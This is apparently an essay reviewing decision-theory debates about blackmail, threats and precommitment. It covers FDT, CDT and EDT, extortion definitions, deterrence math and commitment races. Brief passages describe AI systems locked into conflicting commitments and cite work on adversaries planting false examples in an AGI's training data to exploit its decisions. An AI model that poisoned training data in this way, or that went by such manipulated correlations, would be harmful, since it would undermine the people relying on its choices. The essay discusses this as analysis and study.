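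The post also objects that FDT can't win anything unless it gives definite verdicts. A blackmailer's model of his victim won't be an exact copy of her decision procedure, so FDT can give a verdict only if there is a fact about whether the model's output would change if hers did. The post takes an example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly when ours wouldn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the sign means to its users. One commenter replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has a plausible method for telling when two physical systems run the same algorithm, and that it would treat these calculators as the same with different labels.

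### Procreation

Schwarz gives another case in which he thinks FDT agents live much worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and lives well.

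One commenter on Schwarz's post traces the reasoning back through the man's grandfather and earlier ancestors to someone who had no such reason to have children. That ancestor would have declined, so the family could never have existed. Another commenter says the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replies that the man needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can handle the case without paradox.

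A third commenter argues that the comparison is unfair because the two agents face different payoffs. For the CDT agent, not having children leads to a good life, while for the FDT agent it means never having existed. One could try to make the comparison fair by giving each agent a father who followed the same theory as he does.

The result then depends on whom we count. Suppose that a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and that 5% of men who decide against children have a son by accident. Every possible FDT son exists and scores 10. Only 5% of possible CDT sons exist, but each of them scores 100. FDT therefore does better if we average over possible sons (10 against 5), and CDT does better if we average over actual sons (100 against 10). The termite case raises the same question, because we have to decide whether to count homeowners who never receive the letter.

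One reader, commenting on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that agents who win would have the children. That is hard to defend in Schwarz's original version, where the father followed FDT regardless of which theory his son follows, so a CDT son both exists and has a good life.

Procreation is awkward for FDT because the man's disposition did not influence his father. He has children only because he treats his father's choice and his own as one output of the same decision procedure. A blackmail victim doesn't need to reason this way, since the blackmailer has studied her in particular. The case is therefore evidence against FDT as a general theory but not against refusing to pay.

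### Simulated populations

Some researchers have tried to compare the theories by experiment. In Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated agents play games and reproduce according to what they earn. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators get 7 each, and two defectors get 4 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1.

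Topper began with equal numbers of agents who always cooperate, agents who always defect (representing CDT) and FDT agents. Each player received a signal about the other's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their expected score in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents eventually took over the population of 10,000, even in a run that began with a large majority of defectors. When the signal was correct 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and had no advantage.

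Topper also ran Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using payoffs of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over quickly. When he drew the payoffs and the accuracy at random, they took over in three of the first six runs.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning agent in Newcomb's problem against a predictor who reads its policy. The agent, which knew the payoffs, took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which was the best policy in each case.

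Topper's runs include neither blackmail nor EDT agents, but the figures for mechanical blackmail suggest that in a similar run, refusers would slowly spread if all the blackmailers were predictors with a 0.09% error rate. Payers would spread instead if more than about one blackmailer in 10,000 threatened everyone.

These experiments also can't show which measure is correct, because their designers have already chosen one. Topper hopes that watching one type of agent spread will dissolve the philosophical question. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He says CDT agents generally do better on that test, but admits he can't prove that it is the right test to use.

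### Changing what the agent wants

If refusing blackmail is so useful, one might expect evolution to have produced people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this could happen without any change in decision theory, since a CDT agent with enough pride or desire for revenge would refuse.

His second example is the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. If both twins confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A twin who cares about both sentences equally wants to minimize the total. If her sister stays silent, silence gives a total of two years and confessing gives ten. If her sister confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent with these preferences can stay silent.

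For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

James, the commenter who objected to confusing goals with strategies, thinks thought experiments should work like software tests. A theory passes if it finds the strategy with the highest score, and changing the agent's goals removes the standard for judging it. Schwarz answers that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view functional decision theory fails all the tests in his post.

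Pride is also less sensitive to circumstances than a policy. In mechanical blackmail, a victim proud enough to refuse would still refuse if the blackmailer mistook 10% of refusers for payers, whereas an FDT agent would pay him. If he threatened the proud victim by mistake, she would lose $1,000,000 like any other refuser. The result would satisfy her by her own standards, but it would be no improvement if measured only in dollars.

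### Gauthier, Fisher and the starting point of a policy

The idea of judging more than the single act is older than FDT. Schwarz says FDT closely resembles the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma motivated both. In 1989 Gauthier argued that people facing problems like Newcomb's should evaluate plans rather than separate decisions. Schwarz groups Fisher's theory with others that recommend choosing an act according to whether agents who do well are disposed to perform it. He complained that the draft of the FDT paper he refereed mentioned neither philosopher, and the public version cites Gauthier but not Fisher.

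A theory based only on the agent's own disposition would differ from FDT in Procreation. It would permit the man to remain childless, because his disposition couldn't have affected his father's choice. In mechanical blackmail, both theories would recommend that the victim refuse.

But a theory that evaluates plans or dispositions causally has to say when they begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she follows the policy CDT would have committed her to just before her first decision, she takes one box, because that commitment would have preceded the scan. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.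 By the same rule, a blackmail victim's reply could depend on whether she had made some trivial choice before the blackmailer studied her.

### Taking money from a CDT agent

The victim of mechanical blackmail can't escape without loss once the program is running. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a CDT agent could lose nothing but still chooses to lose money.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. They both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than he paid. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing.

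A CDT agent treats the contents as already settled. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing money. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. He can foresee that after buying it, he will think it is probably empty and regret the purchase.

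A second version guarantees the loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

The seller doesn't need to be good at predicting. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer thinks that at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, but the box he buys is worth only about 99 cents on average.

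Defenders of CDT could reply that the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, which would give him an even chance of finding the $3. Schwarz has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomize. But the seller could empty both boxes if she saw the buyer toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also want a theory that works for predictable agents, such as a computer program whose source code the seller has read. Defenders could also require ratifiable choices, but this doesn't help a buyer without a coin, because none of his three options is ratifiable. They could have him choose by policy, which stops him from paying on Monday, but in the single-step version he still buys a box.

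Their most promising repair has the buyer use a range of probabilities instead of one. He judges each box by the least favorable probability in that range, so he buys neither, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They regard the Adversarial Offer as a devastating counterexample to CDT unless the theory is changed in some such way.

EDT agents are open to similar treatment. A homeowner who pays in response to the termite letter has a sound house and could have refused at no cost. In a two-step version, a homeowner who puts the chance of termites at 10% and expects to pay if the letter comes will spend up to $900 beforehand on a device that forces her to refuse. If a salesman charges her $800 for it, she ends up $800 poorer than a homeowner who simply refuses, whether or not she has termites.

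Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the CDT buyer's inconsistency more serious, because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify his change of view. The EDT homeowner's change is easier to explain because it happens when the letter arrives, but she still loses the $800.

Conitzer also argues against EDT with a case that needs no predictor. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a woman who follows EDT and wakes during an experiment without knowing which day it is. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her bets that together guarantee she loses money, and she accepts them even if she understands what he is doing.

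An FDT agent avoids the losses in the termite letter and the Adversarial Offer. In Parfit's hitchhiker, however, she pays the driver $1,000 after reaching the city, when she could keep the money. If we judge only from that moment, her loss is as voluntary as the EDT homeowner's. If we judge from the desert, she gives up $1,000 to save her life, whereas the homeowner gains nothing by paying on either measure.

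## Deciding when to refuse: what counts as a threat and how the threatener reacts

In mechanical blackmail, the best policy to adopt beforehand was to refuse. A person who wants to turn this into a general rule, such as "Never give in to threats", needs a way to recognize threats, or she will also turn down many good bargains. She also needs to know whether refusing would change how the threatener behaves.

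An example from Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* helps with both problems. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she ends up with $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

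### Harm relative to a default

The most common test compares what happens to the victim if he refuses with a default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had demanded anything. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses this test. Armstrong says a threat alone isn't extortion, because both sides in ordinary bargaining constantly threaten to walk away. A threat becomes extortion if carrying it out would leave the victim below the default and the sender worse off, and the sender makes it only to get the victim to give in. Alice's threat meets these conditions, but a threat to keep a painting she was selling Bob would not, because Bob would still have his $10,000.

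The default is easy to identify for Bob, but it can be much harder to identify in other cases. Kiener's *Coercion* discusses an example from Robert Nozick in which a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, because the owner shouldn't be beating anyone or owning slaves. Nozick thought we should use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

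Nozick's answer may be right as a moral description, but it would be a bad guide to when to refuse. The owner was going to beat the slave anyway, so a slave with a firm policy of refusing would still be beaten.

The moral baseline also has trouble with blackmail in the everyday sense. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report a criminal unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and it wouldn't make the criminal worse off than he is entitled to be. Philosophers who still want to call the proposal illegitimate have to add that reporting the crimes has no proper connection with the demand.

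### What the sender would do if nobody could respond

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, looked for a way to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining that didn't depend on choosing a default, so that he could design decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. In the comments, Yudkowsky proposed considering what someone making a threat would do if the victim ignored such threats. If publishing some letters would hurt the blackmailer, he wouldn't bother to threaten a victim who ignored such threats, so his demand is blackmail.

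By this test, Alice is making a threat, because she would never spend $500 to ruin someone who couldn't respond. The slave owner isn't, because he beats the slave regardless. The test correctly identifies him as someone whom refusal won't deter, but it doesn't settle whether he is wronging the slave.

A commenter on Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes a similar point about mortgages. A bank warns a borrower that it will repossess her house if she stops paying. Once she has stopped, repossession is in the bank's own interest, so the bank is only telling her what it will do. If she treats the warning as a threat and ignores it, she will lose her house.

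A sender can disguise a threat by changing his own preferences. If he trained himself to enjoy publishing secrets, he would publish them even if nobody could pay him, and his demand would no longer look like a threat. Samin replies that it still counts as a threat if the sender, or someone else, created that preference to influence his victims. This closes the loophole, but the victim now has to know how the sender acquired his preferences.

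Yudkowsky's test can also disagree with the one based on a default. Armstrong imagines someone who owns a bauble that can save a civilization from destruction. The owner has bound himself to reject any price below 99.9% of everything the civilization is worth. If the civilization refuses, it dies, as it would have without his offer, so he hasn't harmed it relative to the default. But the bauble is worth little to him, and he would accept much less if holding out couldn't influence the buyers. By Yudkowsky's test, his refusal to sell for less looks like a threat. Yudkowsky, however, treats the case as a problem about dividing the gains from trade, and says nobody has worked out in general what a fair division is.

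### Blackmail as a bargain one has decided to reject

Another commenter on Armstrong's post argued that trade and blackmail differ less than they seem to, because in both cases two people are dividing a gain. We can describe Alice and Bob's case this way too. If Alice doesn't press the button, Bob saves $10,000 and she saves $500, so they have $10,500 to divide. The obvious division is for each of them to keep what they already have. Alice proposes to take $1,500 and leave Bob $9,000.

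This makes her demand resemble a move in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The commenter wedrifid concluded that calling something blackmail is what it feels like to decide to reject an offer in this game. Vladimir Nesov found this account satisfactory. He had suggested earlier that "blackmail" is just the name for a feeling that one shouldn't cooperate.

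If Nesov is right, "Refuse blackmail" is almost empty advice, because people call an offer blackmail only after they have decided to refuse it. His view does explain why people argue so much over the word: they disagree about which division is the obvious one, and someone who thinks she is entitled to more will call the other side's price blackmail. But we can't use his view to decide when rejecting an offer is wise, since a borrower who is sure that her bank is blackmailing her can still lose her house if she refuses to pay.

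What the demand is called therefore matters less to someone choosing a policy than whether the sender would have acted differently if he had expected her to refuse. Yudkowsky's test comes closest to this, but it is based only on what the sender wants. A sender who wants only the money may still be impossible to deter, because he can't predict how his victims will respond or has other people to impress.

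### When refusal deters

Alice first has to make Bob believe her. Daniel Ellsberg observes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968, reprinted from a 1959 lecture) that threats are naturally implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and get her nothing. In Shavell and Spier's analysis, *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002), a threatener who can't bind herself to carry out a threat can't extract any money with it if carrying it out would leave her worse off. Alice therefore needs something like the unstoppable program in mechanical blackmail, or a reputation that she would lose by backing down.

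Suppose she has a device that will press the button automatically if Bob doesn't pay. If q is the chance that he gives in, she gains $1,000 with probability q and loses $500 with probability 1 − q. Threatening him pays only if

1,000 × q > 500 × (1 − q), or equivalently q > 1/3

So she profits only if Bob gives in more than one time in three. Baumann describes her position by the ratio r of her possible gain to her possible loss, which is 2 here. She breaks even when the chance of Bob giving in is 1 / (1 + r). If the button cost her $5,000, r would be 0.2 and she would need Bob to give in more than five times in six.

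Baumann expects extortion to work well only if this ratio is above 1 and two other conditions hold. The victim must lose less by giving in than by holding out, and the threat must hurt him more than it hurts the threatener. Alice's threat easily satisfies both. By Baumann's standards, mechanical blackmail is a very poor threat, because the ratio is only 0.001 and the program hurts the blackmailer as much as his victim.

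A victim can also try to change the ratio. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If Bob is certain to use it after she uses hers, carrying out her threat will cost her $2,500 instead of $500. The ratio falls from 2 to 0.4, and she needs him to give in more than about 71% of the time. But retaliating would leave him even worse off, so he has to convince her that he would do it.

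A reputation for refusing protects Bob only if Alice knows about it and takes it into account. It won't protect him if she mistakes him for someone who pays, and the break-even error rate for mechanical blackmail showed how expensive that mistake can be. It also won't help if she sends the same demand to everybody without predicting how they will respond. In either case, Bob's policy loses him $10,000 without having influenced her.

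### Threats against groups

Refusing can also fail against a threatener who predicts accurately. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong considers a threatener with twenty targets. If one of them resists, the threatener can hurt that one to show the other nineteen that he is serious, so he may even hope that somebody resists.

With Baumann's figures, Alice would spend $500 to ruin the one target who refused and collect $19,000 from the others. Ruining the refuser would be profitable even if the example persuaded only one person to pay who otherwise wouldn't have. Alice may therefore press the button even if she knows the refuser's policy is firm, because the other targets are watching.

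The incentives reverse when there is one target and many potential threateners, as when a government announces that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists. If the government pays one group, it encourages the rest. A group that carries out its threat has no other targets to frighten into paying.

Armstrong thinks this also explains why it is easier to resist a hard bargainer than an extorter. Fewer people offer deals to a trader who is known for wrecking them unless he gets his way. But an extorter's targets can't avoid him, so a frightening reputation helps him.

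Armstrong's example in *Blackmail, continued* is the American plea bargain. Prosecutors threaten defendants with enormous sentences to persuade them to plead guilty to a lesser charge. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally have to take someone who refuses to trial and seek the enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept such a bargain is likely to be chosen for this. If all defendants were updateless agents, they would all refuse, and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. But not all defendants are updateless, and Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

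One commenter suggested that updateless agents could avoid the threats by proving that they were different from other defendants. Another pointed out that the prosecutors would also have to convince everyone else that they could tell these agents from ordinary defendants, since otherwise letting one refuser off would encourage ordinary defendants to refuse.

A third compared the typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everybody, is lenient to those who plead guilty and is harsh to the rest. The script doesn't respond to anything a defendant signals about herself. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script only because it works, so they would change it if enough defendants refused to plead guilty. That is probably true, but it doesn't help the first few who refuse.

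An FDT agent in this position has to estimate how many other defendants decide as she does. If only ten out of a thousand do, their joint refusal won't change how prosecutors act and all ten will get the long sentence, so she should take the bargain. If nearly all the defendants decide as she does, she should refuse.

Baumann considers whether victims would be safer in a group. Suppose Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If they would all join in punishing her, she would have less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose. If they wouldn't, she could threaten them separately. She could also threaten all ten together, but then each would be tempted to refuse and hope the others paid enough to satisfy her. Baumann isn't sure whether splitting up would help them overall.

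### Competing commitments

So far Bob has chosen a policy and Alice has adapted to it. She could equally well choose a policy and leave Bob to adapt.

*The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's account of a model of Yudkowsky's, describes a baron and a countess who have had an affair. Each would lose 100 units of utility if it came out, and the baron wants a payment worth 10. He considers the tactics he could commit to, such as staying silent whatever happens, and works out how the countess would respond to each. If he commits to revealing the affair unless she pays, she treats his commitment as fixed. She prefers losing 10 to losing 100, so she pays, and he never has to carry out the threat, which would have hurt him as much as her.

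One reader asked why the countess couldn't already have bound herself never to respond to blackmail. Another answered, "Who precommits first wins."

The same is true of Alice and Bob. In the table, if Bob commits, he will refuse to pay no matter what Alice does, and if Alice commits, she will press the button whenever Bob doesn't pay.

| Who commits | What the other does | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
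|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, and Alice sees it in time | Makes no threat | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alice, and Bob sees it in time | Pays | Gains $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Both, before either sees the other's commitment | Neither can back down | Loses $500 | Loses $10,000 |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that people or machines who care only about consequences will be tempted to commit as early as possible, where "early" refers to how little each side has learned about the other, not to clock time. Once Alice knows that Bob will refuse no matter what, her best option is to leave him alone, so she would do better to commit before finding out. Bob has the same reason to avoid learning about her, so both have an incentive to make irreversible decisions while they are still ignorant of each other.

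Commitments to punish threats can lead to conflict when agents disagree about what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to fight a war that neither wants.

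An updateless agent can act as though she had made the best commitment long ago, but this may not solve the problem, because the threatener can be updateless too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that two such agents are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Neither lets the other's commitment influence her, so whether she holds firm depends on how likely she thought it was, before learning anything, that the other would give way. The two may have started with different beliefs about that.

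Baumann considers the extreme case in which both agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. He finds two outcomes equally plausible. The victim may refuse and the threatener, foreseeing this, do nothing, or the threatener may commit to carrying out the threat and the victim, foreseeing that, pay. Being better at prediction may even be a disadvantage, since the agent that can see the other's commitment has to adapt to it.

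A more optimistic post about superintelligent AI, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that an agent that has committed to retaliating won't receive threats, because carrying them out would only bring the threatener losses. The post leaves open what happens if both sides commit without first looking at what the other has done. A commenter on Samin's post thinks that victims may have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another, but adds that other differences may favor threateners.

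Mechanical blackmail avoids this problem by stipulating that the blackmailer always adapts to his forecast of the victim's response, so the victim has effectively committed first. The case shows that it is good to be a refuser when threateners adapt to their victims, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Giving in some of the time

Bob can pay sometimes and refuse at other times. In his post, Samin recommends giving in just often enough that the threatener makes no profit.

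Suppose Bob pays 33% of the time, slightly below the break-even rate. Alice then loses an average of $5 by threatening him (0.33 × $1,000 − 0.67 × $500 = −$5). If she knows this, she will leave him alone, just as she would if he always refused. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $7,030 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

The rule comes from a solution to the ultimatum game in *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. Suppose the players are dividing $10 and a fair split is $5 each. A responder who accepts every offer will soon get very low offers. She can prevent this by rejecting everything below $5, but then she gets nothing from anyone who offers her $4, including people who made an honest mistake about what was fair.

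Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if she accepts, so he can expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5. An offer of $1 would leave him $9, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/9, and he can again expect slightly less than $5. Any unfair offer therefore earns him less on average than offering her half. She gets an average of about $3.33 from the $4 offers and 56 cents from the $1 offers.

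A commenter had thought of a simpler rule, which is to accept 40% of the time if the offer is 40% of the money, 10% of the time if it is 10%, and so on. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice. Samin agrees that it works, but Yudkowsky's rule wastes less because it accepts unfair offers as often as it can without rewarding them.

The same calculation applies to threats. If the threatener demands d and would lose c by carrying out the threat, the victim can give in with any probability below c / (c + d) without making the threat profitable on average. The table shows this limit and her average loss at the limit if she is threatened anyway.

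| Case | Demand | Cost to the threatener | Damage to the victim | Highest rate of giving in | Average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands very little | $10 | $500 | $10,000 | 98% | $206 |
| Alice's original demand | $1,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 33.3% | $7,000 |
| Alice demands nearly everything | $9,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 5.3% | $9,947 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | $1,998 |

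In the last row, the blackmailer has so much to lose that his victim can pay about 999 times in 1,000 and still make it unprofitable to threaten her. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses about $2,000 on average, whereas someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000. Always refusing becomes worse than always paying once his error rate reaches 0.1%, but paying 99.9% of the time remains better than always paying until his error rate reaches about 50%.

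It works so well here only because the program would hurt the blackmailer badly. Suppose that in Schwarz's case, where the blackmailer demands $1, exposing the victim cost the blackmailer just $1. The victim could then pay no more than half the time, and she would be ruined whenever she didn't pay.

The rule still does harm when someone makes a threat or an unfair offer anyway. After a $4 offer, both players get nothing slightly more than one time in six. If Alice has already committed and won't reconsider, randomizing gains Bob nothing over paying, and two times out of three he loses everything. The rule also doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, since a victim who draws a random number that requires refusal must still accept ruin.

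To decide how often to pay, the victim has to know what carrying out the threat would cost the threatener. If pressing the button cost Alice only $100, the limit would be about 9%, and if Bob paid 33% of the time, she would make an average profit of $263. Samin advises victims who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

Repeated offers cause a further problem. A proposer could open with a $1 offer, which succeeds about half the time, and offer an even split whenever it fails. Samin calculates that this proposer would average $7. The responder can protect herself by rejecting early offers, explaining her rule, and randomizing only when an offer is clearly final. But one commenter points out that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and the responder can't always tell this from a tactic.

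The threatener has to know how often the victim pays and care about it. If Alice has only heard that Bob once paid somebody, she may assume that he always does. DiGiovanni objects that policies of this kind work only if the other side chooses its policy in response. The threatener may refuse to adjust his demands to how often the victim pays, for the same reason that she refuses to adjust how often she pays to his commitments.

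In mechanical blackmail, a victim who pays 99.9% of the time is safe if the blackmailer can foresee how often she pays but not what her random number will be this time. If he can foresee the number as well, he will start the program only when she is going to pay. She will then lose about $999 on average, almost as much as if she always paid.

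## Judging whether the cases are realistic enough to count

A defender of a theory that does badly in a blackmail case can reply that nobody will ever receive a blackmail letter like the one described, or that the description contradicts itself. We can't learn anything about how to choose from a contradictory description. But if the case is merely unlikely, each theory still gives a verdict on it, and the question is how much a bad verdict matters.

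### Contradictory cases and unlikely ones

Suppose the predictor in mechanical blackmail is perfect and starts his program only against people who will pay. If a woman is certain of this and also certain that she will refuse, she must assign zero probability to receiving a demand. If one arrives anyway, she has to abandon one of those beliefs. A story in which both beliefs are true and she still receives the demand is contradictory.

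It can still be true that a woman would refuse a demand she never receives, just as it can be true that a computer program would print "refuse" if someone typed a 7, even if nobody ever does. The predictor needs only that fact about her. The contradiction therefore rules out stories in which a perfect predictor threatens a refuser, but we can still compare the policies of paying and refusing.

The termite letter doesn't have this problem, because its sender also writes to refusers when they have termites.

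A small error rate removes the contradiction from mechanical blackmail, but a refuser who receives a demand can then conclude either that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her or that he isn't the careful predictor she took him for. A careful predictor who mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers would send a demand to about one refuser in 1,100. Suppose she had thought there was one chance in 1,000 that he simply threatens everybody. Once she receives a demand, that chance rises to about 53% by Bayes' rule.

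This small doubt also makes paying the better policy, since a refuser now expects to lose about $1,900 and a payer $1,000. The version of the case in which an FDT agent refuses is therefore coherent, but it requires the victim to be surer of her blackmailer's methods than most people could be of a stranger's.

### What each case has to assume

The termite letter and mechanical blackmail seem to need the same unlikely circumstances, but they depend on them to very different degrees.

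| Assumption | Termite letter | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The sender predicts the reply accurately | Barely needed. An EDT agent pays unless his accuracy is below about 50.14%. | Essential. Refusing is the better policy only if he mistakes fewer than one refuser in 1,000 for a payer. |
| The recipient trusts the sender | She needs to give his honesty only a small chance. | She must believe that paying will stop the program. |
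| The recipient knows the sender's rule | Essential. Without it, her reply tells her nothing about the house. | An FDT agent needs it to refuse. CDT and EDT agents pay without it. |
| The situation won't recur | Barely needed. | Needed if the demand is a large share of the damage. |

The termite letter also assumes that the sender knows whether the house has termites, but he can be unreliable about that too. Let a be the chance that he is right about the reply and h the chance that he is right about the house. If his errors are independent, the letter is as informative as one from a sender who is always right about the house and predicts the reply with accuracy ah + (1 − a)(1 − h). The second term covers the cases where he is wrong about both, since the two errors cancel out. If he is right 90% of the time about each, the combined accuracy is 82%. With a 10% prior chance of termites, an EDT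 agent who receives the letter then expects to lose about $25,000 by paying and $336,000 by refusing, so she still pays.

Honesty matters less than one might expect. Suppose the homeowner suspects that the letter is a fraud and that its author sent it to every house in the street. Let g be the chance she gives to an honest and perfect predictor, and p the prior chance of termites. Then:

P(termites | pay, letter) = p(1 − g) / (1 − pg)

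P(termites | refuse, letter) = p / [1 − (1 − p)g]

With a 10% prior, she pays if g is above about 0.55%, or one chance in 180. A con artist who had made no inspection or prediction could therefore collect $1,000 from an EDT agent who was almost sure he was lying. A sensible person would give a stranger's letter far less credit than one chance in 180, but the sender doesn't need a well-earned reputation for honesty to get paid.

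Repetition can give even a CDT agent a reason to refuse: if paying invites further demands, refusing prevents them. In mechanical blackmail this reason is weak, since refusing costs her an extra $999,000 and would have to prevent more than 999 later demands of $1,000. It is stronger in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the stock trader would lose $200 million by paying twice and $150 million by refusing once. A CDT trader would refuse if it expected that to prevent even one more demand. Much real blackmail can recur, so CDT agents would resist more of it than the one-off cases suggest.

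### What the termite sender would earn

With a 10% chance of termites, nine out of ten households that would pay have no termites and send the money. The sender therefore collects an average of $900 from each such household he investigates. He gets nothing from refusers, but his rule requires him to inspect their houses too. If each investigation cost him $150, he would lose money unless at least one household in six would pay.

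The sender could sell inspections instead. In the case as described, nobody has a reason to buy one, because knowing about the termites doesn't reduce the damage. But if early treatment would prevent $50,000 of the damage, an inspection would be worth up to $5,000 to an owner who thought termites 10% likely. The sender could then charge $1,000 for it and collect from owners with or without termites, whatever decision theory they follow, without having to predict anyone's behavior.

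The blackmailer's letter gives his findings for free to homeowners who refuse to pay. The scheme makes sense only if the information is nearly useless to homeowners and many of them follow EDT. The researcher in Evidential Blackmail could also profit without blackmail, since someone who knows whether a scandal is about to hit a company could trade its shares.

These are good reasons to expect few termite letters, but some might still be sent, because a sender who had found one rich EDT agent wouldn't need to find others. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an adversary who exploits an agent by making it believe that a bad choice is correlated with a good outcome, perhaps by planting false examples in its training data. If adversaries can do this, the fact that such correlations seldom arise naturally doesn't make the agent safe.

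### Whether rarity matters

Soares and Fallenstein consider the objection that people seldom meet copies of themselves. They reply that they want a formal account of the best available decision, and that edge cases help in finding one. They also distrust success under ordinary conditions. In a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation without those computers, the same algorithm would have produced a real oscillator. A decision procedure that works in every test could similarly rely on some feature of the tests.

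An artificial case can also work like a controlled experiment. In the termite letter, paying causes nothing good and only provides good news, so the case tests whether a theory recommends paying for news alone. Isaacs and Levinstein's Torture case produces a similar result without a predictor, which suggests that the strange letter-writer isn't the source of the problem.

On the other hand, people have little practice in judging such cases, so their intuitions may be weak evidence. Sjölander complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and thinks such claims risk being little more than subjective opinions.

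Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related worry about their own theory, FDT. They admit that it is odd to refuse a blackmailer whose program is already running. A critic might take this as evidence that FDT will fail in some fair problem nobody has thought of yet, and might add that Yudkowsky and Soares picked their examples by hand. They reply that FDT agents are no more deluded than CDT agents. That may be true, but it doesn't show that their examples are representative.

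Distrusting intuition weakens the verdict on mechanical blackmail more than the verdict on the termite letter. In the letter case, refusing to pay is both the better policy and the act with the better effects, so a critic can defend refusing without relying on intuition. In mechanical blackmail, the best policy and the best act differ, and people on each side call the other side's verdict absurd.

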